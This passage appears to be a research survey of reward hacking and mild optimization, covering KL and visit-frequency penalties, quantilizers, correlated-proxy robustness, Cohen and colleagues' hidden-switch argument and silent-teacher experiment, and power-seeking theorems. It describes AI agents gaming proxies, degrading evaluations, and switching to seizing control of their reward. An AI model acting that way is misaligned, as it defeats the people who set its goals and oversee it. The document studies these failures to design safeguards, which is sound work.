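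In Shapiro and Li (2024), *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control*, nature and the chooser move at the same time at each stage, as in the second row. Shapiro and Li prove that if nature's sets of distributions are convex and some technical conditions hold, the value of the game with random policies does not depend on who moves first, just as in the captain's single crossing.

The third row differs because nature's choice on one day fixes its choice on the others, so the captain can infer from the first delay where the storm is. Robust models often exclude this by assuming "s-rectangularity", which means that nature's choices in different states are independent. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that a stationary policy can then be optimal, although it may have to be random. If nature also chooses separately for each action, a deterministic stationary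 policy can be optimal. Without such independence, the best policy may need both memory and randomness, and finding it is computationally intractable in general.

A flawed proxy is most like the third row, because the flaw stays in the same place. But the chooser usually sees only the proxy, and so cannot learn from earlier steps where the flaw is. A captain who never learned the delays would again have a guarantee of 50 hours. A fixed schedule of four northern and six southern crossings would guarantee 52, so even this captain would gain little from randomizing. Over a long run, varying one's choices on a fixed schedule can give most of the protection that randomizing gives, provided nothing reacts to the schedule.

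### Mixing whole policies

In 2007, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire applied the minimax approach to unknown objectives. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and that an expert has demonstrated the task. Their method finds a mixture of policies that does at least as well as the expert, up to a small error, whatever the weights are.

Suppose a courier firm cares about speed and safety but cannot say how much each matters. The expert scores 0.5 for speed and 0.4 for safety. A fast policy scores 0.9 and 0.2, and a careful one scores 0.3 and 0.8. Either policy could do worse than the expert, depending on the weights. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss averages 0.6 for speed and 0.5 for safety, which beats the expert by 0.1 for any non-negative weights that sum to 1. The guarantee fails if the firm also cares about something other than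 speed and safety.

If the deliveries are separate, tossing the coin before each one is safer than tossing it once for all of them, just as splitting patients between two treatments is safer than giving them all the treatment chosen by a single toss.

### Small changes that accumulate

Developers usually limit each action's probability with a KL penalty, but this may barely limit the visit frequencies. Suppose an agent in a good state has a 0.1% chance at each step of moving to a permanent bad state. With λ = 0.999, it spends half its discounted time in the bad state. Doubling the chance to 0.2% raises that share to two thirds, yet the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities averages only about 0.0001 nats per step.

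Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to prove that penalizing the average divergence in action probabilities cannot guarantee an improvement over the base policy. Their proof covers many divergences and any fixed way of scaling the penalty. They choose a run long enough to make the average negligible. A longer run would not make a penalty on the total divergence negligible. In the example the total is about 0.13 nats, and the KL divergence between the visit frequencies can never exceed this total.

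Their simulated tasks show the same problem. In the insulin task, the proxy gives weight to the price of insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy did. Its action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's typical glucose level ended up far outside the healthy range.

The proxies in the other tasks have different flaws. In traffic control, software drives a few cars among human drivers, and average speed is the proxy for short commutes. The maximizer blocks an on-ramp so that the highway flows freely. In the pandemic task, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In the tomato task, a robot gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler because every plant looks watered from there.

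The next table compares chi-squared penalties on action probabilities with chi-squared penalties on visit frequencies, where a visit is a state and the action taken there. It gives the median true reward over five training runs, again at the best penalty strength.

| Task | Base policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
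| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits did better than the penalty on actions in all four tasks. In insulin dosing, it achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, while the penalty on actions did slightly worse than the base policy. In the pandemic task, the penalty on visits achieved only 11%. What the penalty counts also matters. In traffic control, a chi-squared penalty that counted states but not actions scored −2.18, hardly better than the base policy.

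The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, because its answer does not affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction to matter for chatbots trained on longer conversations or with tools.

Carey's quantilizers learned from complete human games, so the cap of 1/q applied to a whole game. But in Hopper, the one task where they beat imitation, the program used the average of the movements its network predicted at each joint, rather than choosing one at random. Human players could apply only full force in either direction or none, so the program often made movements that no player had made, and the quantilizer's bound does not cover these.

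### Guarding against every correlated objective

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) improve on the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues derived from the correlation r between proxy and true reward. They find the worst true reward with this correlation and train the policy against it.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base averages, and let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward. We can split the policy's departure from the base visit frequencies into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder. The first part accounts for g² of the chi-squared divergence, and the correlation already determines its effect on the true reward. The opponent can exploit only the remainder, so

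gain in true reward ≥ rg − √((1 − r²)(χ² − g²)).

In Gans's chatbot example, this formula guarantees a true value of 0.875 for a draw from the top half of the base distribution, compared with 0.83 from the earlier formula. The actual value is 0.88. For the proxy maximizer, the guarantee rises from 0.37 to 0.40, which equals the actual value.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same five tasks. Their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, which is unsurprising because they were trained for it, and were competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues also ran a more informative test on the traffic and pandemic tasks, using 1,000 random sets of reward weights at each of several correlations. Their method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

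They also chose the assumed correlation without looking at the true reward, which makes the method more practical. They picked the value with the best worst-case result, such as 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. But they calculated each worst case as if its own correlation were right, and they acknowledge that this makes the results hard to interpret when the real correlation is unknown.

A second version of the method assumes, as Syed and Schapire do, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It had the best worst-case performance when the true objective used only those features, but its performance declined when the objective included features missing from training, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions.

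Both teams estimate the visit ratios because they cannot calculate them directly in large problems. They train a classifier to distinguish the new policy's visits from the base policy's and convert its output into a ratio. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw's team had trained this classifier too little. The resulting policies still spent time in situations that the base policy never visited, where the guarantee does not apply. Training the classifier more reduced that time and improved worst-case performance.

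Part of the error bound that Liu and colleagues prove shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data. The bound also applies to the error averaged over the base policy's visits, and rarely visited states contribute little to that average.

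## What remains of the guarantees when the learner is highly capable?

The quantilizer's limit on expected hidden cost depends only on the largest density ratio and the mean hidden cost under the base distribution, so it holds no matter how capable the program that ranks the actions is.

Capability still matters in two ways. First, a better learner finds more of the rare actions that the proxy wrongly scores highly, so its results come closer to the worst case the bound allows. Second, the base distribution usually comes from a learned model of people, which may give some probability to things people would never do.

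A maximizer has a comparable guarantee only if the proxy's error is small for every policy. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than ε. Let m be the policy with the highest proxy value and b the policy with the highest true value. Then

true(m) ≥ proxy(m) − ε ≥ proxy(b) − ε ≥ true(b) − 2ε.

With ε = 0.05, even a perfect optimizer loses at most 0.1. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contrasts this case with one where the error is small on tested examples but may be much larger for the policies the optimizer finds.

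Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that testing falls further behind as AI agents get more tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one aspect of quality to check, and that a fixed share of tool pairs interact, each adding another. If a tenth of the pairs interact and the developer checks one aspect per tool, the checks cover at most 69% of the aspects with 10 tools, 17% with 100 and 2% with 1,000. An optimized agent then puts too little effort into the unchecked aspects. Wang and Huang also conjecture, with only a partial analysis, that beyond some level of capability an agent switches from gaming its evaluation to degrading it.

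The estimate is too pessimistic where one test of the final result covers many interactions at once. Extra tools also add less risk with a quantilizer than with a maximizer, because the quantilizer's bound depends on how much hidden harm people do with those tools, not on how many ways they could be misused.

### How much must a safe proxy contain?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a fully informed maximizer to make it safe. In their model, the proxy scores outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected score.

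Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two ignorant ones. The first follows an uninformed policy, which reflects no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a superb optimizer with an arbitrary goal, such as maximizing the score an untrained network assigns to camera images. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable to get a high score. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values these two agents achieve.

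Let v be the threshold and u the value of optimizing the best arbitrary goal, plus a margin for its variability. Let p be the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments and taken for the easiest outcome. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

[v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))] / p

bits of information about the true objective.

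A toy case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and one in a million is attainable, but the designer does not know in advance which ones are attainable. We can sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent takes the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. With an uninformative proxy, this outcome is safe 0.1% of the time. Raising this to 90% takes at least 8.5 bits per group, or 8.5 million bits in total. If a person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, the designer needs at least 8.5 million such choices. A random policy in the toy case can be safe 95% of the time, because in the model the share of policies that are safe can be much larger than the share of outcomes that are safe.

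Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent that runs a power grid, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes. They acknowledge that a designer can usually patch a particular failure after noticing it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

The formula also implies that if the agent could attain any outcome, p would be 1 and the designer would need only 8.5 bits, enough to specify one safe outcome. The totals are huge because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable, and the agent makes full use of those that are.

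### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about any other. Designers depend on these values being related, because an instruction like "keep the power on" is meant to rule out countless outcomes at once.

Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the result to groups of outcomes that share one true value, assuming independence only between groups. They argue that this hardly reduces the requirement, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. But the reduction can be large if outcomes within a group are attainable independently. If a group contains ten million such outcomes, each attainable with a chance of one in a million, at least one is attainable over 99.99% of the time, and the requirement falls from 8.5 million bits to about 8.5. A real power grid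 lies between these extremes, since its operators can nearly always find some way to keep the power on.

The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable results is independent of what people value. This is doubtful because past human activity has shaped the world to suit people, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out. That later paper also replaces the random policy as a baseline with what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. This is a better baseline for an agent with real control, because random commands to a power grid would do harm. Under the paper's definition, an outcome is more catastrophic the closer its value comes to that of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline.

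*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses fewer assumptions to reach a weaker conclusion, that catastrophe is possible for a wide class of environments and alignment tests. In its restaurant example, the objective rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet within what is feasible, the restaurant maximizes it by serving the most meals and giving up satisfaction completely. The paper does not estimate how likely such results are, because that would require a prior over proxies.

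### A little optimization helps

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can beat the uninformed policies, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts from a uniform random draw among the best uninformed policies and maximizes its expected proxy score minus λ times the KL divergence from that draw. For any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within the limit and a λ at which the agent does better than the draw. The only condition is that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others.

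To see why it holds, start with a very large λ, where the agent copies the draw. Slightly relaxing the penalty changes the expected true value in proportion to the covariance between the policies' proxy and true values. If this covariance is positive on average, a small amount of optimization helps, even if full optimization would be disastrous. Gans's chatbot followed the same pattern.

A designer cannot learn from the theorem which proxy has this property, how large λ should be, or how large the gain will be. The gain may be tiny. For example, if a robot's starting point is to fall over and lie still, a little optimization would make it only slightly more useful. Designers who want useful work need a more skilled starting point, which in practice means a model trained to imitate people.

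### When the base distribution is a learned imitator

Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but a model of that person assigns a 1% chance to pressing it because the model has too little evidence to rule that out. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use this kind of example in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) to show that an agent can stay close to a model of a person without staying close to the person.

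More data does not directly solve this, because standard training controls the divergence in the other direction. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that the divergence from an expert to a model trained on the expert's demonstrations shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This ensures that the model gives enough probability to what the expert does, but it puts little limit on rare additional behaviour.

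Cohen and colleagues prove, in four steps, a stronger result for an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person it imitates and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs.

1. Take any hypothesis about how the person behaves, and an event that has never happened before.
2. Write a second hypothesis that is identical until the event happens and then switches to maximizing the agent's reward.
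3. Both hypotheses fit the data equally well, because the event has not happened yet. If the switch adds 100 bits to the program, the second keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the first one's weight, however much data the imitator sees.
4. After the event, the agent can follow the second hypothesis for the rest of its life at a total cost of at most 100 bits of KL divergence, or 69 nats.

Spread over 10,000 actions, this comes to about 0.007 nats per action. More training data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next new event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They also assume that the agent can find strategies with nearly maximal reward, and that such strategies are dangerous, for example because they involve seizing control of the reward.

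As with other rare errors, a density-ratio cap protects far better here than a KL limit. If the imitator assigns the switch a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰, a KL limit of 6.6 nats still allows the agent to make the switch 10% of the time. A quantilizer that draws whole runs from the imitator's top thousandth has a KL divergence of at most 6.9 nats, but makes the switch at most once in 10²⁷ runs. This protection depends on the imitator assigning the dangerous behaviour a very low probability.

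### A silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. In each conversation, an agent wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The agent could depart from Mixtral's predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

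The agents learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tended to get a silent student, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Since empty turns are short, many of them fit into the 256 tokens of a conversation. The agents used most of their budget on the first few empty turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 20 nats, they could also switch from double to single line spacing, which left room for even more turns. When comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the unmodified model's teacher over the 10-nat agents' in 85% of pairs and over the 20-nat agents' in 89%.

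With a departure of 10 nats from the imitator, an agent can always do something that the imitator does in only one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agents moved further from people than from the imitator. This is a guess about the training data, though, and silence is not a catastrophe. The experiment shows that an agent can push an imitator into a simple, unnatural pattern with a small departure, but not that it would wait for a new event and then seize control.

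One objection is that no real network considers every computable hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues reply that their idealized imitator is an extremely careful and open-minded reasoner, so its failure is a warning about real imitators as they become more careful. But the theorem does not establish how much probability a real network assigns to a hidden switch, which could be much more or much less than the idealized imitator assigns.

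### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it.

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
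| Ask for help | | | 0.1 |

If the set contains the correct hypothesis, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the person. The same argument restores the quantilizer's bound, because an agent that takes an action at most r times as often as the imitator also takes it at most r times as often as the person.

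*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that events that are extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator in charge. The result requires the world to react to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The probability that the imitator asks for help falls to zero over time, but the total number of requests can keep growing. For example, a probability that falls as 1/√t satisfies the theorem and leads to about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and 2,000 in the first million.

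Nobody knows how to build this imitator efficiently. An obvious approximation is to train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this when catastrophe is possible, unless there is strong reason to think the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. If all the models make the same mistake and overestimate a probability, the lowest estimate is still too high.

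### Why random choices can also seek power

Choosing at random does not by itself make an agent avoid power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die now, or survive and later reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. The table counts the cases in which each decision rule makes survival more likely than death.

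| Rule | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equally likely | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize utility | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Minimize utility | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Softmax with λ = 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Draw from outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Draw from all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last column is the same for every rule because each outcome has each utility equally often across the six cases. A rule that considers only utilities must therefore pick each outcome a third of the time on average, and two of the three outcomes require survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove general versions of this result for these rules, as well as for best-of-N and a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution. If keeping options open leads to many more outcomes than giving them up, most ways of assigning utilities favour keeping them open.

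The effect of a randomized rule depends on whether it randomizes over outcomes or over individual movements. Someone who turns a steering wheel at random soon leaves the road, while someone who drives to a randomly chosen destination has to stay on it. Capability lets an agent choose among distant outcomes, which is why an untrained robot is harmless but a highly capable optimizer with a random goal is not. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a weak learner that never finds the way out of the first room stays there whatever the reward, while a better explorer leaves it under most rewards.

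A base distribution built from human behaviour breaks the symmetry behind these results. People seize control of other people's affairs less often than they would if every possible outcome were equally likely, and a capped rule can increase how often this happens only by a limited factor.

The theorem also does not establish what trained systems will do. "Most" refers to rearrangements of a reward function, and developers do not choose rewards by rearranging them at random. Turner and Tadepalli note that their results do not prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI, and need not be worrying if the system shares human interests or if its training cannot redirect it towards outcomes that require power. A trained network also may not pursue the reward it was trained on.

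Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that such theorems establish too little to support fears of human disempowerment. Money helps with most goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about others and the law. To argue for catastrophe, one has to show that AI agents would value power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and counting the utility functions that favour power-seeking does not show this. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it answered no, with sensible reasons. The answer shows that the model can state the moral objection, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave after developers had trained it hard to raise a score.

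### The price of staying close to people

A rule that limits how much the probability of disaster can rise also limits how much the probability of success can rise. Suppose people succeed at a task with probability s and cause a disaster with probability h, and the proxy ranks every success above every failure. A quantilizer needs q = 2s to succeed half the time, so its probability of disaster can be as high as h/(2s). If h is one in a billion, the results are as follows.

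| How often people succeed | q needed to succeed half the time | Largest probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 | 1 in 200 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.000002 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000002 | 1 in 2 |

The protection is excellent for tasks people often manage but disappears for tasks they almost never do. These figures also cover only a single run. A capable system that is cheap to run may attempt a task far more often than people ever did, so even a risk of one in 200 million per run may add up to a substantial one.

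Cohen and colleagues accept the same tradeoff when they limit KL divergence from their pessimistic imitator. They expect the limit to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but offer no way to reach the best possible performance. Still, a system that produced work as good as the best tenth of human work, quickly and around the clock, would be very valuable. It could be superhuman in speed and consistency without using any method that people would find strange. However, a long sequence of ordinary steps loosens the bound unless the KL limit applies to the whole run.

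### Is the protection worth it?

The best argument for mild optimization of advanced systems is that it does not require anyone to foresee how the proxy will fail. Patching known flaws becomes less reassuring as a learner gets better at finding new ones. Mild optimization also remains useful if Marklund and colleagues have greatly overestimated how much information a safe proxy needs.

A serious argument against randomizing is that its protection may be unnecessary in the cases where it is practical. If advanced systems understand instructions about as well as people do, their remaining errors may resemble Thorstad's example of a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. A maximizer with such a flaw might do little damage, so restraining it would reduce performance for little benefit. This argument depends on the error staying small under strong optimization,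 which good behaviour on ordinary tasks cannot establish.

The more damaging objection is that the protection fails where the benefits of advanced AI would be largest. Developers want such systems partly for tasks that nobody can do yet, such as curing certain diseases. Successful plans for these tasks have almost no probability under a base distribution of human behaviour. A tight limit on departures from that distribution therefore makes success very unlikely, while a loose one permits disasters that people almost never cause, including handing the task to an unrestrained maximizer.

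Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing this trade-off by continuing to update the proxy while the system works. People could correct the system as they watch it act, and it could ask them about outcomes it is unsure of. In the search for a new medical treatment, for example, the system could propose candidates that no person would have thought of, and researchers would decide which ones to test. The base distribution would then have to cover only the ordinary steps of proposing and testing, which people already carry out and whose record of harm is known. This works only as long as the researchers can recognize a dangerous proposal.
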